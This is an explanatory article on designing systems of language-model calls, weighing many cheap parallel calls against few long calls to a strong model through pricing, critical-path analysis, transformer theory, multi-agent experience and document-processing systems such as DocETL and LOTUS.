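# Many Cheap AI Calls or a Few Strong Ones: Throughput, Depth and Oversight

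## What a model call is, and the two ways of arranging calls

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Other software uses the model through calls, each consisting of one request and the output the model returns. A chatbot may answer a question with one call, but a program that checks ten thousand contracts makes thousands, and its builders have to decide how to spend limited money and time on them.

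Developers can pay for a few calls to a strong model and let it reason at length in each, or pay for many small calls, run them in parallel and combine the results. Google used the second approach to process the web long before language models were very useful. Many systems mix the two approaches.

### Tokens, windows and prices

A model works on tokens, which OpenAI defines as small units of information that its models process and generate. In English text, a token is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF at about 125,000. The count depends on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* says the same text comes to about 30% more tokens on that model, the company's cheapest, than on its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reports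 about 25% more on a long prompt of his own. Prices per token are therefore only roughly comparable between models.

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's most capable model, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Anthropic's current models have windows of 1 million tokens.

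Providers charge for input and output separately, and output costs more. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, write the bill for one call as a sum of two products:

cost = (price per input token × input length) + (price per output token × output length)

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its general model for the most demanding work, and $0.10 and $0.50 for Haiku 5.5. A token from the strong model thus costs 80 times as much as one from the cheap model. Before Haiku 5.5 came out in October 2026, it cost ten times as much. The cheap model then was Haiku 4.5, at $1 and $5 by Willison's account, and the strong one was Fable 5.1, which cost $10 and $50 until its successor replaced it on November 9 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Any comparison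 of cheap and strong calls that relies on prices from before that autumn needs redoing.

The price per token can rise with the length of the prompt. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, though about 90% of requests to the earlier Haiku stayed under that length, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5*. OpenAI doubles Astra's input price and raises its output price by half above 272,000 tokens. Fable 5.2 has no such surcharge. Anthropic and OpenAI both halve the price for work that can wait in a batch and double it for a fast mode. Anthropic's fast mode produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly.

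### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time from a request to its finished answer, and throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time. Because of how a model produces text, a builder can often raise throughput a hundredfold without reducing latency.

Chen and colleagues divide a call into two phases. In prefilling, the model processes the whole prompt. In decoding, it generates the output one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. When the prompt is fairly short, latency grows roughly in line with output length. Extra machines do little to speed up one long answer, because its tokens must be generated in order. Two separate calls don't depend on each other in this way, so a provider can run them at the same time.

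### A strong model is one thing, a long chain of reasoning another

Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and most let the user set how much. OpenAI and Anthropic both call this setting "effort". It is separate from how strong the model is.

Depth here means the number of consecutive reasoning steps that each need the result of the one before. Checking whether an invoice has a date on it takes very little depth, while proving a theorem may take hundreds of such steps. Output length is only a rough guide to depth. Translating fifty sentences produces a long output but takes hardly any depth, because no sentence depends on the previous one. A shallow call is one that does little reasoning on a small, self-contained piece of work.

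Either kind of model can make either kind of call. Willison gave Haiku 5.5 his usual test, which is to write the code for a vector image of a pelican riding a bicycle. At low effort, the model took 7 seconds and cost 0.0936 cents, which at list price means roughly 1,900 output tokens. At maximum effort, it took 5 minutes 9 seconds and produced 67,647 output tokens for 3.38 cents. He made only one drawing per setting, so the test is much weaker evidence about quality than about time and cost, though he did get a good bicycle frame at every setting above low. A quick answer of 1,900 output tokens from the stronger Fable 5.2 would cost about 7.6 cents, more than twice as much as Haiku's five-minute run.

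People who compare "a few strong calls" with "many cheap ones" often change both the model and the depth at once, then credit the result to whichever they had in mind. A fair test has to keep one of them constant.

### MapReduce, and its first relatives among language models

The pattern of many small calls takes its name and vocabulary from MapReduce, a system built at Google. By the early 2000s, Google's engineers had written hundreds of programs that did simple things, such as counting requests for each web page, but had to run on hundreds or thousands of machines to finish in reasonable time. These programs had far more code for distributing data and handling machine failures than for the task itself. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) proposed that the programmer write only two functions and leave the rest to a shared library.

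The standard example of MapReduce is counting words in a large collection of documents. The map function takes one document and emits a pair for every word in it, consisting of the word and the number 1. The library groups the pairs by word. The reduce function then takes one word with its list of 1s and adds them up. Each document can be mapped independently, so a master program can split the input into pieces of 16 to 64 megabytes, assign them to idle worker machines, and rerun a failed machine's work. In August 2004, Google logged 29,423 MapReduce jobs. On average, a job used 157 worker machines, took a little over ten minutes, and had 1.2 workers fail.

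In the map step of a system built on language models, many calls each handle one piece of the work independently. In the reduce step, a model, a vote or ordinary code combines their outputs into one result. The harness is the software around the model that cuts up the input, makes the calls and passes the data along. It does the job of Google's master program.

One of the earliest substantial uses of this arrangement with language models was *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The aim was to train a model on a task that people can barely supervise, since nobody can judge a summary of a novel without spending days on the novel. The design came from earlier proposals by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others for breaking a hard task into parts small enough for a person to check, but the result looks much like MapReduce. The model, a version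 of GPT-3, had a window of 2,048 tokens, and the training books averaged over 100,000 words. So a fixed program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised each chunk. The program then joined runs of summaries (typically 10 to 13 at the lowest level) for the model to summarise in turn, and this repeated until there was a single summary of the book. Each level shortened the text by a factor of five to ten.

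The team tested it on 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. Readers gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7 and over 15% a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too. The model's average score was still well below the average for human-written summaries, partly because errors built up from level to level.

Two assumptions that hold at Google hold less well here. Dean and Ghemawat's map functions were nearly all deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output. For deterministic functions, their library guaranteed the same result that one machine working alone would have produced. Wu and colleagues found that moving the boundaries between chunks changed the final summary a good deal, even with the randomness in the model's word choice switched off.

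The other assumption is that each part can be handled independently of the rest. A call that was given only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* summarised a request for a character's hand as a proposal of marriage, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. Wu and colleagues had tried to limit this sort of mistake by giving each call the summaries of earlier sections at the same level. That helped, but later calls then had to wait for earlier ones, so they could no longer all run at once.

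Context windows have grown almost five-hundredfold since then, and most novels now fit into one call. The original reason for splitting text, that it would not fit, now applies to far fewer jobs. The remaining reasons are price, speed and accuracy. Chen and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model's results on tasks such as retrieval and summarisation typically get worse as the input grows, even when it fits in the window.

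### Total work and the critical path

Two quantities describe the cost in time of any arrangement of calls. Total work is all the computation that a job uses, added up over every call. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. If a harness can run *p* calls at once, then

time ≥ total work ÷ *p*, and time ≥ critical path

whichever is larger. More calls at once help until the critical path takes over, and then they stop helping.

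Chen and colleagues draw a system of calls as a graph in which each node is a call or a piece of ordinary code, and each arrow carries data from one node to the next. The critical path is the slowest route through the graph. Two graphs with the same number of calls can have very different critical paths. In *Parallel Primitives for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Fergus Finn, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, compares two ways to merge many chunks of text into one summary when each call can merge only two. In the first, one call merges the first two chunks, the next call merges the result with the third chunk, and so on. With 1,000 chunks, that makes 999 calls in a row. The second is a tree, in which 500 calls merge the chunks in pairs, 250 calls merge the results in pairs, and so on until a single summary is left after ten rounds. The tree also takes 999 calls, but its critical path is ten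 calls long.

The tree gives the same answer only if merging is associative, meaning that the grouping does not matter. Addition is associative because (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Finn thinks that merging summaries is approximately associative, and that results "end up in the same neighborhood" whatever the order. He offers no measurements for this, and each merge can drop something needed for a later merge.

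### Four arrangements

"Many calls" can mean at least four different things, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

In MapReduce proper, each call processes different reports, chapters or files. The total work is about that of processing all the material once, plus reading the instructions once per call. The critical path is one map call followed by the reduce step.

Calls can also repeat one problem. Every call gets the same input, and total work grows with the number of attempts, but the wait hardly grows. The harness may then take a vote or keep the highest-scoring attempt. The second method, known as best-of-N, needs a verifier, which is a test, a program or another model that judges whether an output is correct or how good it is. Errors combine differently here than when the data is split. In Chen and colleagues' framework, when calls count things in separate pieces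 of a text, the error of the total can be as large as the sum of their errors. When calls each write the same program and a good set of tests picks the winner, the error is that of the best attempt. A second attempt can therefore make up for a failed first one, whereas with split data, a fault that one call misses in its own report stays missed.

An agent is a model run in a loop, in which it can use tools and take many steps toward a goal. In a lead-and-workers arrangement, one agent, the lead, divides a task and assembles the result, while other agents, the workers, carry out the parts. In plain MapReduce the programmer fixes the division beforehand, whereas a lead can decide it as it goes, looking at what came back and sending out more work. Each such round lengthens the critical path. Anthropic's largest public demonstration so far used a lead with workers. Business Today's *Anthropic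 launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* relays the company's claim that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system, with drivers, windows and an installer. The workers can be weaker models than the lead. For example, Anthropic markets Haiku 5.5 as a helper to its larger models on coding tasks, according to the Free Press Journal.

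Finally, peers can share messages without a lead. Each agent posts what it has found or intends to do, reads what the others have posted, and adjusts. A large group of agents working on one goal, with or without a lead, is often called a swarm. Without a lead, agents may have to read many messages from each other. If 10 agents each post a 200-token message per round and read all the others, they read 18,000 tokens in total. With 100 agents, the total is nearly 2 million, about 110 times as much. Designers can reduce this by limiting which agents read each other's messages, but an agent may then miss a message it needs.

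Real systems nest these arrangements. A lead may give a worker a set of documents, and the worker may run a map step over them, with three attempts at each document.

### A thousand reports

A builder might want to know which faults turn up most often in a thousand inspection reports of 3,000 tokens each, a little longer than an average web page. The reports total 3 million input tokens, too many for a 1-million-token window. Even a builder who wants as few calls as possible needs four, with 250 reports in each, and then has to combine the four answers, so both designs have a reduce step at this size.

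Suppose the map step produces 200 tokens of notes per report, and one final call reads all 200,000 tokens and writes a 2,000-token answer. At current list prices, not counting the instructions, the costs are as follows.

| Model | Map step, 1,000 calls | Map step, 4 calls | Reduce step, 1 call |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $32.00 | $32.00 | $1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $40.00 | $75.00 | $2.10 |
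| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.40 | $2.00 | $0.11 |

Fable 5.2 costs the same either way, because Anthropic charges one rate for prompts of any length. Astra and Haiku 5.5 have surcharges on long prompts, which alone makes small calls cheaper. A mixed job, with Haiku 5.5 on the map step and Fable 5.2 on the reduce step, costs $2.08, four fifths of which is for the single final call. If the builder sets a list of fault types in advance and has each call pick from it, ordinary code can do the counting, as in Google's word count, and the reduce step costs almost nothing.

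Some of these assumptions affect the cost a lot. If each call reasons for 2,000 tokens before it writes its notes, which is about what Haiku used on the low-effort pelican, output costs far more than input, and the map step rises by $80 on Fable 5.2 and by $1 on Haiku 5.5. Long instructions also add up, because every call needs its own copy. Over a thousand calls, a 2,000-token instruction adds 2 million input tokens, or $16 on Fable 5.2. Providers reduce this cost through caching, where they store a repeated piece of prompt and charge much less to reuse it. At Anthropic's cache price of $0.20 per million tokens, the same instructions would cost about $0.40 if every call found them in the cache.

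Suppose each of the thousand calls takes 5 seconds. Running them one after another takes 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Running 100 at once takes ten rounds of 5 seconds, so the map step finishes in 50 seconds if no slow call holds up the rest. Throughput rises from one report every 5 seconds to 20 reports a second, while the latency of each call, the total work and the bill stay the same.

If the reduce call takes 20 seconds, running a hundred calls at once cuts the whole job from 5,020 seconds to 70. Running all thousand at once would cut it to 25 seconds, so ten times as many simultaneous calls would make the job less than three times as fast. The job can't take less than 25 seconds, because that is the length of the critical path.

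The provider may not allow even a hundred calls at once. At that pace the map step sends 3.6 million input tokens a minute. OpenAI limits Astra customers to 1 million tokens a minute on its "Build" tier and 4 million on the next tier up, "Launch". The map step therefore fits just under the Launch limit, but on the Build tier it takes about three minutes, however many calls the harness tries to run at once.

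## The case for a few calls to a strong model

The thousand inspection reports suit parallel calls because no report depends on another. People who favor a few long calls to a strong model tend to have other work in mind, such as proving a theorem, finding a bug, or designing a program whose parts have to fit together. They argue that some steps can't start until others finish, that separate calls make conflicting decisions, and that important details can be lost whenever one call passes information to another.

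### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose each row of a 1,000-row table holds the number of another row. A worker starts at row 17, goes to the row whose number is written there, and continues this way for 512 lookups. A second worker can't start the last 256 lookups early, because nobody knows where they begin until the first 256 are done. A thousand workers would be no faster than one, because all 512 lookups are on the critical path.

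Workers can get around this with a method called pointer jumping. Each worker takes a row and finds where two lookups lead from it, which gives a new table of double jumps. Repeating this on the new table gives jumps of four, then eight. After nine rounds, the table shows where 512 lookups lead from every row. This takes 9,000 lookups instead of 512, but only nine rounds.

It works because the chain has only 1,000 possible places. In a proof or a debugging session, each step leads to a new situation, and 100 yes-or-no facts can describe about 10³⁰ different situations, too many for anyone to work out in advance what follows from each. The pointer chain represents serial work well as long as nobody can list the possible places beforehand.

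### How much a transformer can do per token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, using the results of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can do in a row before it produces its next token, however long the prompt is.

Theorists make this precise with circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits that have fixed depth, use simple logic gates (including ones that take a majority vote), and grow only moderately with the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. If certain classes of problems differ, as most theorists believe, such a transformer can't simulate every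 finite-state machine (a device that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule) or always tell whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. Both problems are closely related to the pointer chain.

Written reasoning changes this. Each token that the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can store a result as text and go through all its layers again. On the pointer chain, it would write down one row number after another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that with *T* written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much the number of steps matters as the input length *n* grows:

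| Written steps | What a transformer can then solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, and still not paths in directed graphs |
| About *n* | Any finite-state machine |
| About *n*² | Paths in directed graphs |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. One layer was enough for the simplest version of addition with a fixed modulus, which is a parallel task. The other three tasks were combining a long list of reshufflings into one, repeatedly squaring a number, and working out the output of a logic circuit, all of which theorists believe need serial work. Without written steps, the models either needed a great many layers for these three tasks or failed, but with written steps they succeeded once they had more than a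 small number of layers. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still put transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰.

These theorems are about what a transformer could compute with the right weights, which training may not find. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, so a model with many layers may handle a short chain without writing out intermediate steps.

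According to the theory, adding parallel calls that each write a one-word answer can't replace written steps. A thousand such calls, followed by a reduce call that also writes one word, go through the model's layers only about twice in a row, and using ten thousand calls doesn't increase that number.

But this argument supports long reasoning, and a cheap model can reason at length too, as Haiku 5.5 did on Willison's pelican test. A series of short calls, each given the previous call's output, can also supply the steps.

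The better reason for using a strong model on serial work is that errors compound. A model that gets each of 512 lookups right 99% of the time gets the whole chain right only 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% per lookup, it gets the whole chain right 60% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them, which is too pessimistic for a model that checks its work. Still, two models with nearly equal accuracy on a single step can differ greatly on a long chain.

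### Which real tasks are serial

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems need more serial computation and that parallel computation alone isn't enough. In an easy Sudoku, for example, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so extra solvers don't help.

Liu and colleagues define "inherently serial" strictly. They count a problem as parallel if circuits of reasonable size can solve it in a depth that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input size. The pointer table is parallel by this standard, since nine rounds can replace 512. Their clearest example of a serial problem is Rule 110, which updates a row of on-or-off cells using eight simple rules. Rule 110 can simulate any computer program, so theorists believe that there is no general shortcut to a distant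 row and that the rows have to be computed in order. The paper also lists the mechanics of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions as serial problems.

The claim about mathematics looks weaker than the rest. Liu and colleagues point out that a school maths problem is a network of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, and that evaluating such networks is inherently serial in general. But that result concerns networks of any size, and a typical school problem has only a handful of steps. They also acknowledge that a problem can be serial in the worst case and still have a parallel solution for most instances people meet, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

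They also cite others' experiments, in which longer chains of reasoning beat majority voting at the same token budget on four sets of competition and textbook maths problems. On a set of PhD-level science questions, longer reasoning kept helping after voting had levelled off. This is decent evidence that longer reasoning works better than repeated attempts at one problem, but it doesn't cover systems that divide the problem up. Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) also note in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* that a model can overthink, so more reasoning doesn't always help.

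Sudoku is also a good example for the other side. In *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave every cell of the grid its own thread of a very small model. Each thread lists the values its cell could still take and waits for messages from cells in the same row, column or box. When only one value is left, the thread sends it to the cell's neighbours and stops. The system solved 72% of 25 × 25 puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved 20% without tools.

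That isn't a fair test of the two designs. The team had trained the small model on exactly this procedure, tried GPT-5 Pro on only 20 puzzles per size, and chose puzzles that a solver can finish by filling in one forced cell after another. The comparison with the same small model working in a single chain is fairer. The single chain's text got so long that the team couldn't train the model on grids larger than 4 × 4.

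Both groups are right about Sudoku. A solver can fill in cells together if they are forced at the same moment, but each wave of cells depends on the one before it. The number of waves sets the length of the critical path, and in a big grid every wave can contain a lot of parallel work.

Most office and programming work also seems to mix sequential and parallel steps. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) gives improving code and fixing bugs as examples of sequential work, which is plausible because each test result affects what to try next. But an agent fixing a bug can still search twenty files in parallel for the likely cause.

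Or suppose that an archive holds a thousand letters, each of which names the next one to open. A thousand cheap calls can read them all at once and note which letter each one names. Ordinary code can then follow the chain almost instantly, because the slow step, reading the letters, can be done in any order. This no longer works if what to look for in a letter depends on what the previous letters said. In that case, a single reader has to go through the letters in order and remember what they said.

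### Decisions that clash

Even when parts of a job can be done at the same time, the results may not fit together. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, made this argument in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). In his example, an agent has to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird past green pipes. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

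Yan thinks that showing both subagents the original request is not enough to fix the problem. In a real product, the agent has usually exchanged several messages with the user and looked things up before dividing the work, and any of those details might change what a subtask means. So his first principle is that agents should share the full record of what they have done.

Even then, the bird and the background may come out in different visual styles, because neither subagent has access to the other's work. His second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results. He recommends a single agent as the default, working through the steps in order with all its earlier actions in its context.

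Small disagreements add up quickly. Suppose five workers each face the same twenty choices that nobody wrote down, such as how to name things or what to do with an empty input. If each worker picks the usual option 99% of the time, the chance that all hundred picks match is 37%. At 90%, it is about 1 in 40,000. Many mismatches are harmless, and a builder can settle the important choices in advance, as with the fixed list of fault types for the inspection reports, but only if the builder thinks of them.

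Yan's essay also describes a case where dividing work between a strong and a weak model worked badly. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often made the wrong edit when the description was slightly ambiguous. By mid-2025, a single model more often did both jobs.

The essay is an experienced builder's report, based on Cognition's own trial and error, and gives no measurements. Cognition has since changed its position in part. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, maintains that swarms of agents writing in parallel still see little real use. He says the arrangement that works is one agent writing while others contribute ideas and criticism. For instance, a second agent that reviews Devin's code finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58% of them severe.

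The reviewer does best when it has seen none of the coding agent's earlier work, which is hard to reconcile with the first principle of 2025. Yan explains that the coding agent has filled its context over hours of work, while the reviewer starts fresh and has to work out what the code does from the code alone. The coding agent, which has the user's request, then decides which of the reported bugs to act on. Full context therefore seems to help an agent make decisions but hinder the checking of them.

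Devin can now also act as a lead that hands pieces of a large task to other Devins. Yan calls this "map-reduce-and-manage" and says it took more work than Cognition expected. The leads gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well and assumed their workers had the same information they did. Workers didn't pass on discoveries that affected the others. Cognition's *Devin can now manage Devins* adds that each worker has its own place to run commands and tests, and that the lead resolves conflicts. This arrangement goes somewhat beyond one writer with helpers. In July 2026 the company launched Security Swarm, which, according to Forkast, finds and validates security flaws.

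Yan thinks the large demonstrations in which many agents built a web browser or a compiler had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. Anthropic's later claim that Fable 5.2 and its workers built an operating system is some evidence against a flat rule. It doesn't settle the matter, because a working prototype is also much easier to judge than a product that people have to like.

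### What a hand-off can lose

*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), which covers a session with Yan, compares multi-agent systems to a game of telephone, where a message loses something each time one player whispers it to the next. Tran and Kiela (2026) state this idea as a theorem in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*.

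Call the correct answer *Y*, everything that a single agent can see *C*, and the messages that agents in a team send each other *M*. The messages depend only on *C*, perhaps with some randomness. A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about the answer but can't create any.

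Suppose a machine has one of four equally likely faults, and its log shows which one. The log then carries two bits of information about the fault. A worker reads the log and reports only that one of the two pumps has failed, so the report carries one bit. A lead model that sees only the report has to guess between the two pumps and will be wrong half the time, however strong it is.

Tran and Kiela connect information to error rates by imagining that the single agent copies the team. It could write the same messages, ignore its other information, and decide as the team would, making exactly as many errors. Since it could also use a better method, its lowest possible error rate can't be higher than the team's.

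This argument is sound, but it assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of *C*, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. Real models don't make full use of their context. If the agent effectively works from a degraded version of *C*, the inequality no longer ranks it above the team, and well-chosen messages may contain more information about the answer than the agent takes in from *C*.

Another problem with using the inequality to compare designs is that it counts information but ignores the work needed to extract it, which is the hard part of most reasoning tasks. A single agent's written reasoning is also just a function of what it has seen. The 512 row numbers it writes down on the pointer chain contain nothing that wasn't already in the table, yet without them it may be unable to find the answer. The derivation also has no term for the number of tokens each side uses, although Tran and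 Kiela present it as an argument about equal budgets.

The inequality also doesn't cover teams whose workers gather information the lead never had, for example by searching the web or running a test. It also doesn't show that a team is at a disadvantage if its final agent can still read the original material, since that agent has *C* as well as the messages.

The argument is strongest where a worker passes on a short report of something nobody else will read. In Wu and colleagues' summaries, for example, a dance became a marriage proposal. A lead model that can open the original passage may be able to correct such a mistake with an extra round, but it first has to detect that something may be missing.

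### When one context grows too long

Models tend to do worse as their input grows, which weakens the assumption that they make full use of it. In Tran and Kiela's tests on one open model, a team working in sequence clearly overtook the single agent only after they had masked or replaced 70% of the context, and it never did so when they only added irrelevant sentences. But adding sentences is a milder test than a coding session of several hours. Cognition says on its product page that when one agent handles too much in a single session, its focus and the quality of each subtask suffer. Cognition has a reason to say so because it sells the alternative, but Yan's account of the fresh reviewer also suggests this.

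A long enough job will overflow any context window. In 2025 Yan proposed having another model compress the history into key details, events and decisions, which he called "hard to get right". Cognition had trained a smaller model to do this. But even a single agent then depends on a hand-off, because it continues from the compressed history, and the data processing inequality applies to that history just as it does to a worker's report.

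How soon a job reaches that point depends on its structure. Liu, Arora and colleagues consider a task with *T* rounds and *N* workers, in which each worker needs messages of *M* tokens from at most *k* others. They assume that the reasoning each worker does grows in line with the messages it reads. The longest context that any one call needs then grows in proportion to

- *T* × *N* × *k* × *M* if one chain does all the work,
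- *T* × *N* × *M* if a lead collects the results after every round,
- *T* × *k* × *M* if workers write to each other directly.

With 10 rounds, 100 workers, 5 neighbours each and messages of 50 tokens, these come to 250,000, 50,000 and 2,500 tokens, up to constant factors. Direct messages save so many tokens because each worker needs to hear from only a few others. If every worker needs to hear from all the rest, direct messages save nothing compared with a lead. Yan recommends a single agent for tasks like that, where everything depends on everything else.

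Long sessions are also expensive, because an agent typically sends its whole history to the model again at each step. If each of 500 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the history reaches 500,000 tokens, which fits in Fable 5.2's window, but by then the model has received about 125 million input tokens in total. These cost roughly $1,000 at list price, or about $25 at the cache price plus a few dollars for the new tokens. Ten agents doing 50 steps each would send about a tenth as many tokens, if the work splits into ten independent parts.

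## The case for many small calls

Suppose a company wants to sort two million support emails by topic. The label for one email doesn't depend on any other, so the critical path is one call long. If the company fixes the list of topics beforehand, the calls' decisions are unlikely to conflict, and each call only has to return a label. A mistake on one email also doesn't affect the others. At 99% accuracy, labeling 512 emails produces about five wrong labels, whereas a chain of 512 dependent lookups almost always includes an error and ends in the wrong place.

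Much office work is like this, such as pulling amounts out of invoices or checking contracts for a clause. Supporters of small calls also argue that models read short inputs more accurately, even when a longer one would fit in the context window, and that even a long chain of steps becomes more reliable when each step has its own call.

### Map, filter and reduce with a model inside

*DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for processing large collections of documents. In one of its cases, journalists wanted to find patterns of misconduct in an archive of California police records.

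A DocETL user writes a list of operations, each with a prompt in plain English and a description of the fields it should return. A map operation runs its prompt on every document separately, for example to list the officers who broke the rules and what each did. A filter keeps the documents for which the model answers yes to a question. A reduce operation groups the results by a field, such as the officer's name, and has a model write one summary per group.

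Google's word count could group its pairs by exact match. Exact matching doesn't work well with text from a model, because one call may return "Officer Smith" and another "J. Smith" for the same person. DocETL therefore has a resolve operation, in which a model compares likely matches and picks one name for each person. On 733 declassified files about paranormal events, the map step produced "UFO Sighting", "Category: UFO Sighting" and "Event Type: UFO Sighting" as three different kinds of event. Adding a resolve step left 83 kinds, which made counts of places per kind more meaningful.

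An optimiser made up of model calls decides how finely to split the work, so users don't have to. It rewrites the pipeline using 13 templates and runs the candidates on a sample of documents, and a model then rates and compares the outputs.

One test involved finding 41 types of clause in 50 legal contracts. The plain pipeline asked for all 41 in one call per contract. The optimiser kept the contracts whole but split the question into 21 calls, each of which covered one to three related types. The share of clauses found rose from 43% to 72%, and the share of extracted passages that were right rose from 34% to 40%. F1, a score that combines the two, rose from 0.379 to 0.477.

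The better version cost $1.46 instead of $0.08 because each of its 21 calls included the whole contract. Both versions used GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024. Shankar and colleagues say the full GPT-4o costs about ten times as much, so a single call to it per contract would have cost less than the 21 small ones. They didn't test that option. Their results show that splitting the task helped a cheap model, but not whether it was the best use of the money.

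Splitting can also save money. On 227 of the police documents, the plain pipeline's reduce step had to reread entire documents, and the job cost $2.24. The optimiser's version cut the documents into pieces, passed on only short extracts, and cost $1.35. The share of summaries that described every instance of misconduct at length rose from 42% to 80%. A model judged the summaries, and its judgements matched a human reader's on 92% of a sample. Finding this version took over 200 trial pipelines and about $100, an expense that only pays off on a large collection. The police records project had already spent more than $50,000 on processing.

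DocETL's successor also searches for cheaper pipelines. It can merge operations, switch models, or replace a call with ordinary code, so some of its rewrites reduce the number of calls. *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (2025) reports that, on six workloads, the system averaged 27% higher accuracy than the next best optimiser and matched that optimiser's best accuracy at 55% of the cost.

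### Sending only the doubtful rows to the strong model

*Semantic Operators* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2024) presents LOTUS, a system that provides a similar set of operations for tables and adds a statistical guarantee. Each operation has a thorough reference method, called the gold algorithm. For a filter, this method asks a strong model about every row. LOTUS may take shortcuts as long as its results stay close enough to those of the reference method. The user sets the target, for instance 90% precision and recall, and the acceptable risk of missing it.

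In the LOTUS filter, a small model scores every row for how likely it is to pass. The strong model labels a sample of the rows, and LOTUS uses these labels to set two cut-offs. Rows that score above the upper cut-off pass, rows below the lower one fail, and only the rows in between go to the strong model. If the small model is bad at the task, more rows go to the strong model. The guarantee covers only agreement with the strong model, so it doesn't help where the strong model is wrong.

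LOTUS checked 1,000 claims against Wikipedia in 190 seconds and got 91.0% right. FacTool, an earlier program that researchers wrote by hand for the same task, took about 90 minutes and got 80.9% right. LOTUS was about 28 times as fast partly because it ran calls in parallel, which FacTool's code didn't support. Running one call at a time, LOTUS was still seven times as fast. A version that sent every row to the strong model took 329 seconds and got 91.2% right, so the shortcuts lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

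The savings are far larger when a job compares pairs. Matching 250 medical articles against some 24,000 possible drug reactions gives about 6.09 million pairs, which the team estimated would take 25 days at one call per pair. LOTUS instead had a model read each article once and predict the reactions in free text. It compared these predictions with the official list using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) and called the model only for the doubtful pairs. This took 5,290 calls and 35 minutes.

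The two teams disagree about whose system does better on this task. Both measured how many of the top five suggestions were right. Shankar and colleagues reported 0.281 for DocETL and 0.213 for their own rebuild of the LOTUS method. Patel and colleagues reported 0.262 for DocETL and 0.265 for LOTUS, but said that about one in three DocETL runs failed and that they left those runs out of the average. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the last step, where DocETL had a model rank the suggestions and the rebuilt LOTUS ranked them by similarity score. When Patel and colleagues ran LOTUS without a model to do the ranking, it scored 0.212, close to the other team's 0.213. So the systems are about level on this task when both have the ranking step, though DocETL was less dependable at the time.

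Prompts also affect quality and cost. In the tests of *SemBench* (2025), LOTUS and a similar system, Palimpzest, gave the best results on filtering and labelling. Their detailed instructions also made them more expensive.

### Do models get worse as inputs grow?

Most of the evidence indicates that models handle long inputs worse than short ones, which is a reason beyond price and speed to split a text that fits in the context window. Researchers disagree about the cause.

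Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that input length itself hurts performance. They tested five models on four tasks, and performance fell with longer inputs even when the model could find all the relevant information and the team had removed every distraction. Shortening the input recovered some of the loss.

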